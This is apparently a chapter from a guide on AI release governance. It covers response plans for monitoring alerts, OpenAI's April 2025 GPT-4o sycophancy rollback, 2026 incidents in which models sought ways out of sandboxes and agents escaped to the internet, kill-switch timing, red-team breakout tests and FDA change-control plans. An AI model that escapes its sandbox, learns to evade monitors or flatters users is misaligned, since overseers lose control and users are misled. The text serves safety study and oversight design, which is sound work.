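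Records of flags can't show what the monitors missed, but people who work with the system may know more. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says interviews with employees help assessors find their blind spots. She says only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

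## Acting on what monitoring finds

An alarm helps only if somebody knows how to respond and has permission to do so. If the failure rate of the chat service in the previous section has doubled, the service produces 100 extra failures each day that its staff spend discussing the alarm. Before release, the developer should decide how to respond to each finding, who may order the response, and what evidence is needed to restore normal service.

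### Five responses, from smallest to largest

A plan for a language-model service could look like this:

| Response | Trigger | Who may order it | Test before normal service returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust a threshold | A filter misses its limit for one kind of error, and another setting would meet both limits | The filter's owner | Both error rates at the new setting, on cases not used to choose it |
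| Repair a filter | No setting meets both limits, or someone finds a way around the filter | The filter's owner and a safety reviewer | The known attack, new variations of it, and all earlier filter tests |
| Restrict a function | Serious failures come from one tool or one group of users | The person on call | Tests of that function with its filters, then a staged return |
| Roll back | The new version fails more often than the old one by more than the margin, or fails once in a way that the gate forbids | The person on call | The full release gate, because a repaired version is a new system |
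| Stop training | A model escapes its isolation, or monitoring stops working | The person on call or an automatic system | New escape attempts against the repaired isolation, and a drill in stopping the run |

A hospital that buys a sepsis model can switch off the alerts and return to its earlier procedure, but it can't stop the supplier from training the model.

The person on call should be able to order the larger stops alone, because a needless pause usually does less harm than a late one. Suppose an alert has a 10% chance of being real, an hour's pause costs $1,000, and an hour of a real failure costs $50,000. Waiting an hour then costs $5,000 on average, compared with $1,000 for pausing. Restarting can require more signatures, since the pause gives people time to gather evidence.

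Even the smallest response has a downside. In the earlier example of a filter that worked badly in one language, lowering its threshold for everyone might catch five more harmful requests but raise the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 0.3%. Over 10 million requests, the filter would block 20,000 more harmless ones. If the language makes up 5% of traffic and the developer lowers the threshold only for that language, the filter would block about 1,000 more.

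Repairs need to be tested on the whole system, because faults that look harmless individually can be harmful in combination. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two security flaws that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI at first thought attackers could not exploit the flaws, but when it combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, the attack worked about half the time.

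Rolling back fixes only faults that the new version introduced. In the earlier example of the halved drug dose, the old version gives the same dangerous advice. A staged release helps to show whether the new version is at fault, because some users still have the old one. If failures rise only among users of the new version, the developer should roll it back, but if they rise equally among users of both versions, the cause is probably outside the model.

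Someone must also be able to overrule the person who wants to keep the system running. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, leadership can approve or reject the recommendations of the company's Safety Advisory Group. The Future of Life Institute urges OpenAI in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) to remove leadership's power to override the advisory group. The board's safety committee could still check the leadership. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, says the committee supposedly has the power to halt a release.

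### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, and finished the next day. The update combined several changes, including one that rewarded the model in training for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. On 2 May, OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial alone. Together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had kept the model from flattering people.

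Tests before release gave mixed evidence. OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI had discussed this risk but had no release test for it. The company had to choose between the testers' unease and the good results, and it released the update.

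Users soon reported that ChatGPT was praising poor ideas. OpenAI found that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The trial with users was weak evidence because people may like a flattering model as much as a better one. Suppose 5% of updates have a serious fault, and expert testers express unease about 60% of the faulty updates and 10% of the others. Their unease then raises the chance of a serious fault from 5% to 24%. If faulty and sound updates are equally likely to please users, a successful user trial leaves it at 24%. The larger number of people in the trial doesn't help, because the trial measured whether users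 liked the update rather than whether it had a serious fault.

OpenAI announced several changes to its release process:

- Problems of behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, can block a release even if the evidence is qualitative and user trials look good.
- Some users can volunteer to try a version and comment on it before release.
- Spot checks and hands-on testing by experts count for more in the decision.
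- Release tests cover sycophancy, and OpenAI improves its other offline tests and user trials.
- The company announces even subtle updates and describes their known limitations.

The first change matters most, because the expert testers had already given a warning and the old process let OpenAI override it when the numbers were good. OpenAI later withheld GPT-6.1 Astra without giving a numerical limit for that decision, which is consistent with this commitment.

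One bad release does not show that every warning should block an update. People remember the warning about GPT-4o because it proved right, and OpenAI has not published how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. A developer can keep a record of this, and can delay a release after a warning until someone has turned the warning into a test. For GPT-4o, testers could have asked the old and new versions to judge 200 business plans, presenting each plan once as the user's own and once as a stranger's. If the old version had judged 20% of the plans more kindly when they were presented as the user's own, and the new version 40%, the difference would have been very unlikely to be due to chance.

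### How the 2026 incidents changed OpenAI's gates

Fifteen months later, monitoring again found failures that OpenAI's release tests had missed. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an internal model trained for long tasks. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and looked for ways out of its sandbox, the isolated environment in which it ran. OpenAI paused employees' access to the model and built new tests from the failures.

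The Hugging Face breach led to a wider pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company immediately paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with access to the internet. It then reviewed each job, and some resumed under new controls while others needed further changes. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. In mid-August its largest planned training run was still on hold, and it was applying the idea of a staged release to training by using smaller runs to test the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment.

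By August, OpenAI had made monitoring a condition for running all reinforcement learning and testing with tools on any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It had previously concentrated on monitoring the work it considered riskiest. The company estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computation as the work being monitored, so a developer has to allow for it when planning a run.

OpenAI tested the expanded monitoring by replaying the records of the Hugging Face incident. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the original breach. This is a useful minimum test, but OpenAI had improved the monitors because of this incident. The replay also doesn't show how quickly people would have acted on the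 alert.

The network escape on 20 September tested that part of the process. The monitors flagged the model within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run was expected to stop automatically but did not, which caused confusion about whether it should have stopped. Staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. If the 30-minute limit OpenAI announced a month earlier covered this alert, the run lasted about two hours too long.

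The Control Room's 35-second cut-off would have shortened this delay only a little unless someone had given the order sooner. But it makes the order harder to evade, because it blocks the model's output without relying on the research job to shut itself down. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that it refuses all requests if the Control Room fails. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has not published independent test results or the number of jobs stopped by false alerts. That number matters because staff who have stopped many harmless jobs may hesitate over the next alert.

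Before resuming frontier model training on 1 October after an 11-day pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company said the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether a determined agent could find a harder route.

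There is little outside evidence on the repairs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two safety research organisations, had separately found weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this.

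A developer who wants a stricter condition for restarting can have two teams search for flaws independently and compare their findings. If one team finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and they have 6 in common, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The teams have found 16 of these, so about 4 remain. If they have only 2 in common, the estimated total is 60, and about 40 remain. The true total is probably higher than the estimate in both cases, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws. After the repairs, a new search should not rely on the first one's results, because they show only where the old system was weak.

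Raj reports that OpenAI now also requires a safety case for any research job in which a model acts as an agent. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Documentation during a run matters because a model can become more capable as it trains, and safeguards that were adequate at the start may no longer be enough.

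### Approving later changes in advance

OpenAI defined many of its new security requirements only after it had stopped work. American law, by contrast, lets medical device makers agree with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in advance on the conditions for later changes. The maker writes a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes to the device and how the maker will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without a new submission each time.

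Congress gave the FDA explicit authority over such plans in December 2022. The agency's guidance for software that uses AI became final in December 2024, and the FDA reissued it in August 2025. It recommends three parts:

1. **Description of modifications.** The maker lists the specific changes it plans, and says whether they will happen automatically or by hand, and at every site or only at some.
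2. **Modification protocol.** For each change, the maker describes how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against fixed acceptance criteria, and release the update to users.
3. **Impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

The changes must keep the device within its intended use. If a modified version fails the acceptance criteria, the maker must not release it under the plan.

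Suppose a company sells software that looks for diabetic eye disease in adults, in photographs from one type of camera. Its authorised plan allows it to retrain the software for two more cameras. For each camera, the company must test the software on 300 patients who have the disease, and the lower 95% confidence limit on the share of them it detects must be at least 87%. The plan sets a similar standard for healthy patients, which the software meets on both cameras.

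| Proposed change | Result | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|
| Add camera A | 280 of 300 detected (93%), lower limit about 90% | Release the update under the plan |
| Add camera B | 265 of 300 detected (88%), lower limit about 84% | Not release it, although the plan covers the camera |
| Accept 84% instead of 87% | None needed | Seek authorisation for a changed plan |
| Detect glaucoma as well | The plan has no test for this | Make a new submission, because the intended use has changed |

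Camera B fails although its measured rate is above 87%, because the criterion applies to the lower limit.

A plan won't stop a bad update if its tests miss the problem. The flattering version of GPT-4o would have passed under such a plan if OpenAI had used its existing offline tests and user trial as the acceptance criteria. The method also works best when the developer can list the changes in advance, but the next version of a general-purpose language model may gain abilities that nobody listed. The developer could still use a plan for narrower changes, such as moving a filter's threshold within a set range or adding a language.

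### When the gate learns only from past failures

Each serious incident should produce a new test. The developer first preserves the full record and identifies the conditions that contributed to the incident, such as a blocked task combined with a spare password. It then recreates those conditions in an isolated environment and checks that the faulty version fails, because if that version passes, the test has not reproduced the failure. Finally, it writes variations of the test and sets a pass mark before testing a repaired version.

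Over time, these tests can make a system look safer than it is. Suppose 100 kinds of failure are equally common and the gate tests for 20 of them. If the developer eliminates those 20 and changes nothing else, the test results go from failure to a perfect score, while failures in use fall by only a fifth. The reduction may be smaller still if engineers train the model on cases that closely resemble the tests. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on the test modelled on the Hugging Face breach, then carried out attacks in AISI's different test, so one such result may be weak evidence of how a model will behave in other settings.

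thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, raises a deeper form of this objection about the long-running model. He credits OpenAI with pausing it, and accepts that repeated rounds of testing can work if the company uses them to find the underlying problem. But he compares patching each visible failure to sitting on a time bomb, because the model still has the tendency to get around its restrictions. A further danger is that training against a monitor teaches the model to avoid the monitor. For this reason, OpenAI's guidelines tell developers not to let automated graders see a model's chain of thought during training, as The Indian Express reports.

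Test cases that engineers haven't seen can show whether a repair works beyond the known examples. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes keeping the tasks used to bring out a model's abilities separate from those used to measure them, since using the same tasks for both can overstate what the model can do. Tests of a repair made after an incident need the same separation. If the repaired model passes all 40 cases that engineers used but fails 6 of 40 new ones of the same kind, the repair is partly fitted to the original cases. Even if it passes all of 30 new cases, the upper limit on its failure rate, at 95% confidence, is still almost 10%.

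Hidden test cases also become less useful over time, because engineers learn a little about them whenever they get a result and adjust the model, even if they never see the cases. A separate team should therefore own the cases, report only what the release decision requires, and replace some of them after each release. The team should write some from scratch, about failures that haven't happened yet, because variations on old incidents can't reveal a new kind of failure.

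A developer can test the release gate itself by comparing forecasts with outcomes. Before each release, it records an upper limit on the rate of every important failure, and after release it measures the real rates. If it has set 200 limits at the 95% level, real rates should exceed about ten of them. If they exceed 30 of them, the limits are too optimistic and the next gate needs a wider margin. The developer should also count how many serious incidents were of a kind no test covered. If nine of the last twelve were, it needs to search for new kinds of failure more than it needs to test extra variations on the known ones.

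### What should reopen an approval

A release decision covers the system, users and conditions named in the claim. When one of these changes, the developer has to ask which part of the old evidence still applies.

| Change | Why the old evidence may no longer hold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New tools | The system can take actions that nobody has tested | Agent tests with the tools connected, and tests of the action filters |
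| New users | They bring a different mix of requests | Subgroup floors, and the comparison of real requests with test cases |
| A stronger model | It may succeed where the old one gave up, or recognise more tests | The full gate, including the filters |
| A new attack | Earlier testers did not know about it | Filter tests and the estimate of misuse risk |

New users can invalidate an approval even if the software stays the same. The hospital that uses an assistant to draft replies to patients had assumed that no kind of message was more than three times as common in use as in the test. If a new clinic makes one kind five times as common, the tests support a limit of 1 in 6,000, not 1 in 10,000. The hospital must then run more tests or keep the assistant out of that clinic.

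OpenAI's long-running model is an example of the third row. Tests designed for models that stopped at the first restriction could not show what a more persistent model would do. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building a more powerful system, starting with the ability to monitor it reliably (Anews, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026).

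AISI adds some less obvious triggers. Developers may let a model handle longer inputs or allow customers to train it further. Outsiders can also change what a released model can do, for example by publishing better software for running it as an agent. A developer that watches only its own updates will miss these changes, so somebody has to follow outside research and reports of new jailbreaks.

Not every change needs months of testing. AISI describes three levels of testing, moving up a level when results are concerning. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including checks and reporting. Standard tests with some expert work take one to two weeks, and the most intensive tests can take several weeks. AISI acknowledges that nobody yet knows how reliably a quick test predicts the result of a thorough one. A new tool that can send money or run code should therefore go straight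 to the tests for agents, even if the automated tests look good.

Approvals should also expire on a fixed date, even if nothing obvious has changed. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI commits under EU rules to reconsider at least every six months whether the safety reports on its most capable models need updating. A fixed date ensures a review after a series of small updates, none of which would have reopened the approval on its own. At each review, the developer should compare the current system with the last version that passed the full gate.
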